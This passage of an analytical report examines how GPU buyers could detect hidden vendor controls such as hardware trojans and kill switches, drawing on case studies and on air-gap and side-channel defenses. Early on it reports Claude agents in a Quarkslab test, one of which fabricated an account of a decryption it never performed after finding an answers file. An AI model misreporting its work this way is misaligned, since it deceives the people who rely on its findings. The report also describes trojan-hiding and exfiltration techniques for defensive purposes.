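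A chip vendor would be unwise to include a message telling AI reviewers to skip a function, because a human who found it would have strong evidence of bad intent. A misleading function name or log message is much easier to explain away.

Ordinary protective code can mislead inspectors even when nobody intends to deceive them. In 2026 the security company Quarkslab gave Claude agents a series of obfuscated programs and asked them to recover hidden text. The agents never untangled the obfuscation. They usually extracted the relevant code and ran it separately, or ran the program in an emulator, which is software that imitates the intended processor. Some programs also checked whether anyone was debugging them, a common defense against tampering, and agents described this harmless code as spyware or a backdoor. In one session, an agent found a file containing the answers and wrote a fluent account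 of a decryption it had never performed. It wrote with equal confidence whether it was right or wrong.

Inspectors should therefore ask for a test that reproduces each finding, as Mjolnir does, and rerun it themselves. They should also be careful about emulating firmware. Quarkslab recommends that developers who want to resist AI analysis mix signs of the real environment into a decryption key, so that an emulated copy produces a believable wrong result instead of an error. A vendor could use the same method to hide code that decrypts only on a genuine GPU.

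### Comparing chips with their design files

A hardware trojan leaves no code to read, so researchers look for differences between the finished chip and its design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers label each generation by a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for smaller features.

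In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers couldn't add trojans to the chips because they were already finished. One group, the red team, changed the design files instead, so that each untouched chip looked like a tampered version of its altered design. They made ten changes per chip, all to cells, the small standard circuits, such as logic gates, that make up most of a digital chip. In four places the chip had a working cell where the altered design showed empty filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the design.

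The blue team didn't know where the changes were. It milled open each package, etched away the silicon from the back, and photographed the lowest layer of circuits with an electron microscope. It then joined the images, lined them up with the design file, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

| Chip | Cells | Area imaged | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
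|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person could check that many images by eye in a day or two. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum notes that one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and better software would catch the three missed changes.

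### Changes that the images don't show

Even better images may not distinguish every type of cell. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to compare the cells' patterns of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. They averaged many copies of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise, but still found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm chip that do different things and have identical patterns. Most pairs were opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

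An improved method found all 24 of the replaced cells in the original experiment. It also reduced the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91, but it raised more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip. The detection result is only limited reassurance, because the original red team chose its changes at random, while a knowledgeable attacker would swap cells for ones that look the same.

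Dorschel and colleagues showed that such an attacker could make Ibex, a small open-source processor, treat every program as if it had the highest privileges by swapping just two cells in a 28 nm version of the design. They never manufactured the altered design, but images of the cells involved showed that the swap would be invisible. The designer can prevent this by avoiding the nine troublesome types of cell, which increased the area of their 28 nm design by only 0.013%. They expect look-alike cells to be more common in more advanced chips, though they tested nothing smaller than 28 nm.

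A dopant-level trojan changes even less. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can make a gate always output the same value without altering any wire or outline. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2013 demonstration of such a trojan by Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson. Special microscopy can reveal dopants, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

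Analog trojans hide the trigger instead. The best-known example is A2, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016. An analog trigger can use a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a chosen wire switches and slowly leaks it away. Normal programs rarely switch the wire fast enough to fill the capacitor, but an attacker's program can do so on purpose. This takes very few parts, whereas an ordinary digital trigger needs enough logic to recognize a secret number or count events. A test that treats the chip as purely digital logic won't represent the analog trigger. Image comparison is more likely to detect it than to detect changed dopants, because the trigger adds physical parts to the chip.

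### From a test chip to a GPU

If a typical cell has four transistors, the 28 nm test chip had about 5.9 million, and the H100, with 80 billion, has roughly 13,600 times as many. At the same speed per transistor, imaging it would take

13,600 × 36 hours ≈ 490,000 hours,

or about 56 years with one microscope. A hundred microscopes could do it in about seven months. The same rate of false alarms would give about five million suspicious cells to check. These are crude estimates, because memory takes up many of a GPU's transistors and the H100's features are much smaller than any in the experiment. Repetition might help, since a GPU contains many copies of the same core and software could compare them with each other. That would expose a change to one copy but not a change to all of them.

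A government could instead examine only the parts that matter most, such as the processors that check firmware and hold keys. A block the size of Caliptra has about as many gates as the 28 nm chip has cells, so examining it would be manageable if the images were good enough. But a trojan elsewhere on the GPU could still leak data or stop the chip.

Imaging destroys the chip, so the owner has to judge the rest from a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contains a trojan, a random sample of *n* misses it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, even if the examination is perfect. One chip is enough if all of them are altered, but if only 1% are, the owner has to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. A trojan in every chip is probably more likely, since a factory prints all chips of one design from the same set of masks, or stencils, and a second set would be expensive.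 The vendor could still target one customer by making a trojan in every chip respond only to a secret key.

Methods that leave the chip intact aren't yet a substitute for destructive ones. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging with enough detail has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging shows too little detail.

The greatest difficulty for someone who distrusts Nvidia is that the comparison requires the design file, which Nvidia would have to supply. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the design is trustworthy and that the danger comes from the factory or from tampering in transit. If Nvidia had put a trojan in the design, the chip would still match the file. Image comparison is therefore a good way for Nvidia to check its manufacturer, but a customer who wants to check Nvidia has to review the design as well.

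Researchers have built automatic detectors for hardware trojans, with mixed results. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognize trojans in chip designs. On their own examples, the networks found 92.3% of the trojans, and 98.66% of the alarms were correct. But in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) argue that public test designs are far smaller than real chips. They generated trojan-like changes in much larger designs, and leading detectors of this kind failed to find them.

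AI agents that read the design as text have had some success on a smaller scale. Mjolnir scanned 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's hardware design and reported five bugs, all of which maintainers confirmed. That is encouraging for a customer who can get Nvidia's design files, but these were mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, in a well-documented public design.

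## How hidden vendor controls were found in products already in use

In tests with planted flaws, reviewers know there may be something to find. Customers rarely have that warning, but a few vendor controls have still been found in products already in use. Most of the documented cases involve trains, buses, solar equipment, firewalls and ordinary processors, and the one that involves Nvidia was never secret.

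### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted this one to reach gamers. The driver checked for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. Nvidia announced the limiter before the card went on sale, so it wasn't a backdoor, but owners couldn't turn it off.

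Windows Central's *Supposedly unhackable RTX 3060 allegedly hacked to improve crypto mining* quotes Nvidia's assurance that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver". Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented this. The protection relied on signature checks of the driver and firmware.

A few weeks later, Nvidia removed the limiter by mistake. It released a beta driver, version 470.05, through Microsoft's program for testing early Windows versions, according to KitGuru. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, installed it and found that the card's mining speed no longer dropped. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* points out that the signature checks did not block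 the driver because it was genuine and signed. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating. Outsiders also worked on bypasses, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on limited cards.

Nvidia's mining limiter shows that the company can ship a control that recognizes one kind of calculation and slows it down. Training would be at least as easy to recognize as mining. But Nvidia announced the limiter publicly and used it on a gaming card, so it is little evidence of a secret limiter in a data-center chip such as the H20, which China's regulator questioned.

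Miners could detect the mining limiter by timing the card, because the limiter was always active and they knew how fast the card should run. A control that slowed some training runs by 2% would be much harder to notice, since ordinary runs vary by that much.

### The Newag trains

The known case closest to a hidden kill switch involves Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, bought eleven of them in 2016. After a million kilometers they needed a major overhaul, and an independent workshop called SPS won the contract for about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 less than Newag's bid.

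BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that SPS took the first train apart in early 2022 and put it back together following the 20,000-page manual. The computer showed the train as ready, but it wouldn't move. A second train failed in the same way, and so did one at another workshop in Szczecin. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual didn't mention one.

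SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and hired three researchers connected with a group called Dragon Sector. They had no source code and no documentation for the control computer. They proceeded as follows:

1. They found a debugging interface on the computer and copied its memory byte by byte, because the manufacturer's tools could only load new software.
2. They extended Ghidra, the reverse-engineering tool, to handle the computer's unusual processor.
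3. They compared the memory of working and immobile trains, looking for values that differed.
4. They changed those values in a spare computer on a desk until it was ready to power the motors, and then installed it in a train.

The first train moved in August 2022, according to Redford, q3k and MrTick, in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a talk by the three researchers. It took them months more to work out why the trains had stopped. Different trains had different locks:

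| Condition in the code | Effect |
|---|---|
| At least ten days at the GPS coordinates of certain workshops, most of them run by Newag's competitors | The train won't run |
| 21 days without moving | The train won't run |
| A component with a new serial number | The train won't run |
| A chosen date | The computer reports a false compressor fault |
| A million kilometers traveled | The train "breaks down" |

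A secret sequence of button presses in the driver's cab could also unlock some trains. A software update removed this function after the media reported that SPS had got a train running. One train contained a device with a mobile-network modem that received the status of the locks. q3k, one of the researchers, wrote that such units in some cases "appeared to be able to lock the train remotely". The team examined the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24.

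The date lock was badly written. It checked that the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer presumably wanted the train to fail from November 21, 2021, around the time of its scheduled overhaul. But the train was in a workshop from before that date until January 2022, when the condition no longer held. It ran normally until November 21, 2022, and then failed for no visible reason. The condition holds on only 21 days a year, ten in November and eleven in December. A test on a random date would therefore have a 6% chance of triggering the lock, though stepping the clock through a single year would have exposed it.

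The locks are well documented, but who wrote them is still disputed. Newag denies adding them, though Woźniak describes in *Newag admits* how its explanations conflict. A spokesman said no such function existed in the source code and mentioned a theory that the hackers had altered the software. Newag then sued the researchers and SPS for copyright infringement, and stated in its lawsuit that they installed no modified software. The researchers had changed only stored settings. Poland's national computer emergency team considered their findings trustworthy. In a letter to parliament, Bilewicz (2024), then Poland's acting national prosecutor, confirmed a criminal investigation into whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains.

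*We've not been trained for this*, by Redford, q3k and MrTick, reports that train operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took the company ten minutes. Newag could evidently remove the locks, whether or not it wrote them.

The locks could have been in the trains for up to six years before anyone noticed, although a later update may have added them. Trains need new certification if their software changes, so the locked versions presumably passed official approval without anyone finding the locks. A reviewer with the source code would probably have questioned the presence of a competitor's workshop coordinates in a train's control program.

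The lawsuit matters to GPU owners because Nvidia's licence also bans reverse engineering. In its white paper, Newag (2025) argues that only an authorized holder of the software may decompile it, and that neither the researchers nor the operator had a licence. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops it from working properly. A European company could probably rely on that ruling if its GPUs had shut down, but it would have a weaker case if it only suspected a backdoor, because it couldn't point to an error.

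### Electric buses inside a mountain

In August 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses without waiting for a breakdown. It took them inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them, and examined how they communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

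The operator Ruter reports in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could reach each of its buses directly for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air. The cameras, which Ruter had also worried about, weren't connected to the internet.

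Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", which is stronger than Ruter's own wording. Ruter inferred the ability from the access it found, and did not report that anyone had stopped a bus remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they don't affect vehicle control. That may be accurate, but Yutong still has the access if its own systems enforce the approval requirement.

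Remote updating is normal in modern vehicles, so the vendor's control over this access did not necessarily make it a backdoor. Ruter learned how far the access reached without reading any source code. Ruter also found that all the bus's outside communication passed through one point, where it could install a firewall and delay updates long enough to inspect them.

A test of this kind works best when a device tries to make contact during the test. If a radio is switched off until a certain date, or receives without transmitting, testers have to find the radio itself.

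### Radios in solar inverters

American experts did look for hidden parts in Chinese solar equipment, but the result was much less certain. In May 2025, Reuters reported that experts who took apart power grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. It reported that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the firewalls that power companies put around inverters, and switching off enough inverters at once could cause blackouts.

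The story relied on two unnamed people, who didn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, Schneier (2025) called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". A radio that the manual doesn't mention might be a backdoor, but it might also be there because the manufacturer uses the same circuit board in several products.

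The US Department of Energy later had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. The labs found two whose communications differed from the documentation and judged both differences unintentional and harmless, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar inverters* (2026). The differences probably arose because documentation often lists only the communication functions that the manufacturer has activated, according to pv magazine India (2026). The department gave its analysis to some energy companies but didn't publish it, Reuters reported in February 2026.

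The laboratories inspected only 30 inverters. If 10% of all inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would have a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of including none of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be 74%. The inspection is therefore good evidence that malicious radios are not widespread, but only if the laboratories chose the inverters at random and would have recognized such a radio. Even then, it is not good evidence that no inverters were altered.

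The US government restricted the products anyway. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made inverters with remote communication or control to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). New models of listed products generally can't get the approval they need to be sold. The commission later narrowed the definition considerably, according to Steptoe, another law firm. As with Kaspersky, the government acted on what the equipment could do, without a public finding that anyone had misused it.

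### Hostile code in Juniper's own source

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls filter traffic and create virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices. Someone had made two separate changes to ScreenOS.

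One backdoor in Juniper's firewall software let anyone who knew a certain password log in remotely as an administrator. The password looked like leftover debugging code, so a reviewer could easily pass over it. It had been in official releases for about two years. After Juniper released a fix, researchers could compare the fixed version with the old one, and the Dutch company Fox-IT said it found the password in six hours.

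The other change dated from 2012 and was subtler. ScreenOS used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which depends on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* and uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as the next *s*.

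Suppose someone chose *Q* so that *P* = *dQ*, and knows *d*. From the output, that person can work out the point *R* = *sQ* by trying about 65,000 values for the missing bits. Then

*dR* = *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which gives the generator's next secret and so every later "random" number, including those that protect the VPN. The intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Both looked like random digits, and nobody can tell from the digits alone whether someone knows *d*.

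Juniper believed it was safe from this weakness because ScreenOS was supposed to pass the output through a second generator. Outside cryptographers found that a programming error skipped that step, but they couldn't tell whether the error was deliberate. Juniper had also never explained how it chose its original *Q*, so they couldn't rule out that someone knew the matching *d* for that one too.

Cryptographers had warned about Dual EC since 2007, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had designed it with a backdoor. Juniper responded that its use of the generator was safe. The intruder's *Q* was already in the code by then, and Juniper took two more years to find it.

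Nobody has publicly proved who made the changes. Juniper appears to have been the victim, but its customers were still exposed because Juniper compiled the hostile code and shipped it as official software. A reproducible build would have matched the source, and a signature check or attestation would have accepted the result. Only someone who read the source and questioned a password or a constant could have caught the changes. The same is true of similar changes to any GPU firmware that generates encryption keys.

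### Years of suspicion about Intel's Management Engine

Nearly every Intel chipset since 2008 has contained a separate processor called the Management Engine. It runs closed, signed firmware whenever the computer has power, even if the main processor is off. It can read the computer's memory and send network traffic without the operating system detecting it. Privacy groups and some security researchers have called it a backdoor, but Intel denies this. Many training clusters use Intel processors, and AMD's have a similar component, so the suspicion also applies to the servers that host the GPUs.

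Reverse engineering was slow at first because Intel compressed the firmware with tables that it stored only in hardware. In 2015 Intel switched to a more familiar type of processor, and researchers made faster progress. In 2017 they reported serious flaws:

- One affected Active Management Technology, a remote-administration feature for businesses. The login check compared the visitor's answer with the correct one only for as many characters as the visitor had sent, so an empty answer always passed. Some affected chipsets dated from 2008.
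- Others let an attacker run code inside the engine itself, including the version in servers. Researchers at the Russian company Positive Technologies also gained debugging access, which let them watch the engine at work.

The empty-password flaw gave outsiders the same access a backdoor would have, but it looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and nobody has shown otherwise. Many skilled people have studied Intel's firmware for years without proving that Intel put a backdoor in it. That is better evidence that there is none than a lack of reports about a component nobody has studied, but the firmware changes with each generation, and everyone could have missed a well-disguised trigger.

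Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that puts Intel's Management Engine into a mostly inactive state soon after the computer starts. Intel confirmed that the setting was for a US government security program. An influential customer had therefore obtained a way to switch off most of the engine, and other buyers didn't know about it. A large buyer of GPUs could ask Nvidia whether any customer has a similar arrangement.

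Intel also openly sold a kill switch. Its Anti-Theft service, which it ended in 2015, could disable a stolen laptop by remote command or when the laptop failed to check in on time.

### What led to each discovery

| Product | Access or flaw | Where it was | Time before discovery | How people learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | Slowed mining | Driver and firmware | None | Nvidia announced it |
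| Newag trains | Stopped the train | Control computer | Up to six years | Breakdowns, then reverse engineering |
| Yutong bus | Could reach power controls | Update system with a SIM card | Not a secret feature | Isolation test |
| Chinese inverters | Undocumented communication | Circuit boards or settings | Unknown | Physical inspection; no malicious function confirmed |
| Juniper ScreenOS | Administrator login and VPN decryption | Vendor's source code | About two and three years | Vendor's internal code review |
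| Intel Management Engine | Serious bugs; no proven vendor backdoor | Chipset firmware | Up to nine years | Reverse engineering |

Source review uncovered the hidden control in one of the six cases. Juniper's own employees found it, and they needed more than three years despite having full access to the code and its history. No outside review of a vendor's source code made the initial discovery in any of the six cases. The British reviewers of Huawei's code likewise reported hundreds of flaws but no deliberate backdoor.

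There are too few cases to estimate a success rate, and the other five can't fairly be counted as failures of source review. Newag's customers and Intel's critics had no source code to read. The Newag locks were much cruder than the constant in ScreenOS, and a competent source reviewer would very likely have found them. The cases are better evidence that customers rarely get a source review than that source review doesn't work.

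Leaks played a smaller part. The driver Nvidia released by mistake disabled a control that was already publicly known, and the Snowden documents drew attention to the right part of ScreenOS but did not lead Juniper to the altered constant. In 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia, demanded that the company remove the mining limiter, and published some of the files. Nobody is known to have found a backdoor in them, but nobody has published an account of a thorough search either.

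### Controls that nobody has found

Discovered controls probably differ from undiscovered ones. Suppose ten products contain controls that often act during normal use, and ten contain controls that wait for a rare signal. If customers discover nine of the first type and one of the second, the first type will make up 90% of known cases, even though the two types are equally common.

If the Newag locks were meant to send repair work back to the manufacturer, they had to stop trains regularly, and each stoppage gave the victims a reason to investigate. The mining limiter also had to act constantly. A wartime kill switch would do nothing before the war, so the chip's owner would have no odd behavior to investigate. Following up on odd behavior, which exposed the Newag locks, would therefore help least against a kill switch, the control that a foreign buyer of GPUs fears most.

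The same reasoning applies to the lack of any public finding against Nvidia. Suppose an analyst again starts with a 5% estimate that the chips contain a hidden control. If researchers would have had a 90% chance of exposing it by now, the lack of a finding should lower the estimate to about 0.5%. If the control would have been dormant, giving them only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 4.5%. The percentages are invented, but they show why years without a public finding are much weaker evidence against a control that has never acted than against one that acts often.

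Ruter avoided part of this problem by asking what the manufacturer could reach, which testers can investigate even if nobody has ever used the access. For a GPU cluster, that means tracing every route by which a command or update could arrive and treating each one as usable, even if nobody has seen it used.

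## What an air gap stops, what it misses and what it costs

Once an owner has traced every route by which a vendor could reach a cluster, the simplest precaution is to cut those routes with an air gap. How much this helps depends on the form of access:

| Form of access | What an air gap stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data out | Bulk export over a network | Disks and parts that leave the building, and slow leaks by radio, sound or power line |
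| Reporting location or use | Messages to the vendor | Logs stored in a part that goes back for repair |
| Disabling the cluster | Live commands | A preset date, a count of operating hours or an expiring licence |
| Altering results | Almost nothing | Code that is already inside and needs no instructions |
| Replacing firmware | Remote updates | Firmware that the owner carries in |

An air gap could trigger a kill switch if a chip is designed to shut down when it stops receiving a renewal code, because isolating the chip also cuts off the code. An owner can test for this by running a few servers in isolation for some months before the cluster becomes essential. The test would reveal a 90-day limit but probably not a three-year one.

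### How malware has crossed air gaps

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged industrial equipment that its creators probably couldn't reach over the internet. Its likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reconstructs how it probably got in. Engineers often program industrial controllers from Windows computers that have no network connection, so the worm copied itself onto removable drives that someone might plug into those computers. It contained all the sabotage code it needed, and copies on the same local network could update one another. It also hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controllers' code.

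Stuxnet logged each computer it infected. From these logs, a Symantec researcher concluded that every infection began outside Natanz, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014). The attackers started with five organizations and relied on the normal movement of people and files to carry the worm into the plant. They also needed several previously unknown Windows flaws and two stolen signing certificates. A chip vendor would need neither, because owners install its signed firmware themselves.

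The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to cross the gap, and about half could only carry stolen data out, so their operators had no way to send new commands. All 17 attacked Windows, whereas training clusters nearly always run Linux. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using radio, sound or any similar channel. Attacks on air-gapped machines have continued since, and ESET (2024) described the group GoldenJackal, which used tools for such machines against targets in Europe.

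An owner should therefore control USB drives and imported files before worrying about exotic leaks. But the survey covers only malware that somebody found, and a radio signal leaves less evidence than an infected drive. Isolation also slows discovery. Security companies learn about new malware from reports their products send back, and products on an air-gapped network can't send any.

The closest known parallel to a chip that silently alters results is fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with high-precision calculation software, according to the security company SentinelOne (The Hacker News, 2026). It was designed to spread through a facility so that all the computers would give equivalent wrong answers. Repeating a calculation on another machine would therefore not have revealed the error.

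Symantec's analysis, *Fast16*, found that the malware looked for simulations of high explosives in two engineering programs. It acted only when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimeter, which uranium reaches only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb, so an ordinary test calculation would have come out right. The mechanism needs no connection to the attacker, so an air gap would not have stopped it once it was inside. A GPU vendor could in principle use a similar trigger, such as a matrix size that occurs only in very large models.

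### Leaks through radio, sound and power lines

Laboratory researchers have sent data out of computers in ways that need no network. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects their measurements. The last column gives the time each channel would need to leak one terabyte of model weights:

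| Channel | Measured rate (bits per second) | Distance | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 | Point-blank | 10 months |
| The same, through a concrete wall | 100,000 | 15 cm | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound in air, with special transmitters | 180,000 | 6 m | 1.4 years |
| Vibration through steel, with special transmitters | 17 million | 6 cm | 5 days |
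| Power line, using only software | 1,000 | Along the cable | 250 years |

For the power line, the calculation is

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 250 years.

Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate would take about a quarter of a second. A channel's low speed therefore protects a large model quite well but doesn't protect a key. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the data it unlocks, so an owner can reduce the risk by keeping encrypted backups inside the building too and by changing keys often.

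The fastest channel requires transmitters pressed against clean, flat steel with gel, and an inspector who opened a server would have a fair chance of noticing them. Radio from memory chips is more worrying because it needs no added parts. But someone still has to put a receiver nearby, which is hard for a chip maker on another continent without an accomplice in the building.

Owners can slow these leaks further with metal enclosures, power-line filters and jammers. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of a channel:

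*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To keep a band one gigahertz wide below 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than that. MIRI estimates that defenses which hold leaks to a few thousand bits per second would cost less than 1% of the cost of the cluster they protect. The estimate is rough, based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

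### Running a cluster without a connection

Training data is one of the easier things to bring across an air gap. Fifteen trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large disks. Software is more work because it changes constantly. For every driver, firmware file and software package, staff have to check the signature and hash outside the air gap, carry the file in, and test it on a spare server before installing it everywhere.

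This care delays security fixes. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that an air gap "does not prevent malicious actors from preying on outdated systems". An unpatched flaw is less dangerous on an isolated server than on one connected to the internet, because fewer attackers can reach it. But malware that arrives on a drive may be able to exploit flaws that other operators fixed a year ago.

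Software that renews its licence over the internet needs an offline licence instead. The owner should find out what happens when that licence expires, because a program that then stops working contains a preset kill switch, even if the contract mentions it. Attestation can work offline with saved reference values or an on-site service such as Nvidia's Trust Outpost.

An air gap also complicates repairs. The vendor's engineers can't log in remotely to diagnose a fault, and if they visit, their laptops could bring in malware, as a contractor's laptop may have done with Stuxnet. A cautious owner would lend them a computer that never leaves the site. Failed parts may contain data, so the owner may prefer to destroy them and give up the warranty replacement. If 2% of 10,000 GPUs failed each year, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $6 million annually.

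Losing remote users is usually the largest cost of an air gap. Suppose an owner's staff keep a cluster busy 60% of the time and outside customers would rent the rest. Without those customers, each hour of useful work costs about 1.67 times as much as it would on a fully used cluster. Two weeks of downtime a year for reviewing updates would waste only about 4% of the cluster's time. A company that rents out GPUs would lose its business by isolating them, while a weapons laboratory would lose little if it could fill the machines with its own work.

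Governments that buy "sovereign" AI installations rarely seem to find a full air gap worth its drawbacks. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) identified 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", its name for ready-made AI data centers. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue. National telecom companies often run these sites and put the GPUs in their existing data centers. In Ecuador, for example, the telecom company Telconet runs an AI factory for local uses such as urban safety.

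Nvidia promises these countries that data will stay within their borders and that a domestic company will operate the machines. Neither promise provides an air gap, since a telecom company earns money from the GPUs by connecting customers to them. An Nvidia chip in Quito also runs the same signed firmware as one in Texas. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such products often change how a country depends on American companies without ending that dependence.

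The American cloud companies' sovereign products also cost more and are harder to run than their ordinary ones. Amazon's cloud division has gone further than most by building a European cloud separate from its global infrastructure. Yet Amazon and Microsoft have both promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. They would have little reason to promise this if local data centers put customers beyond the US government's reach.

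Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, and the requirement it announced has no exception for isolated clusters. A neocloud that serves remote customers can't use an air gap anyway, but one that rents a closed site to a single government might want to. It could ask Nvidia to rely on inspections of the site instead. It could also offer a link that carries only outgoing reports, though a location check based on network delay wouldn't work over it, because the server has to send the chip a message first. A government that owns its cluster and doesn't rent it out isn't a neocloud, so the announced rule doesn't appear to cover it.

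### Between an air gap and an open connection

Owners who can't give up their remote users can still restrict the connection:

| Design | Live commands from outside | Data leaving | Remote users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Blocked | Only by physical transfer or slow leaks | None |
| One-way link inward | Possible if hidden in imported data | As with an air gap | None |
| One-way link outward | Blocked | Possible | Can receive results but not send requests |
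| Outbound allow-list | Possible in replies from approved addresses | Possible inside approved traffic | Yes, through approved addresses |
| Recorded traffic | Not blocked, but recorded | Not blocked, but recorded | Yes |

A one-way link, or data diode, carries data in a single direction. On an optical fiber, it has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. Firmware can't add the missing hardware, so this is much stronger protection than a software setting. An outward link suits a site that mainly needs to publish results or monitoring data without letting a shutdown command in. Two such links in opposite directions work like an ordinary connection unless something checks the data passing through them.

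An allow-list is a firewall rule that permits connections only to named addresses. It would stop a server from contacting Nvidia unless the owner had approved the connection. But Nvidia could open an account as a customer and receive stolen data hidden in the wording or timing of ordinary replies. The firewall should come from a company other than Nvidia, which sells network cards and switches. All traffic has to pass through the firewall, including the management controller's. The buses that Ruter tested had a single exit for traffic, which let the operator filter everything.

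Recording the cluster's outside traffic gives the owner evidence to search later, though it doesn't block anything. If researchers learn in two years how to recognize a hidden message, the owner can check whether the cluster sent one. Stock exchanges already copy and timestamp their network traffic. MIRI estimates that a group of a few hundred GPUs serving customers needs only a few gigabits per second of outside traffic. At five gigabits per second, the recordings would take up 54 terabytes a day, which is affordable to store for at least a few weeks. The owner should also investigate any encrypted connection that no approved program explains.

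### A design that needs no mutually trusted chip

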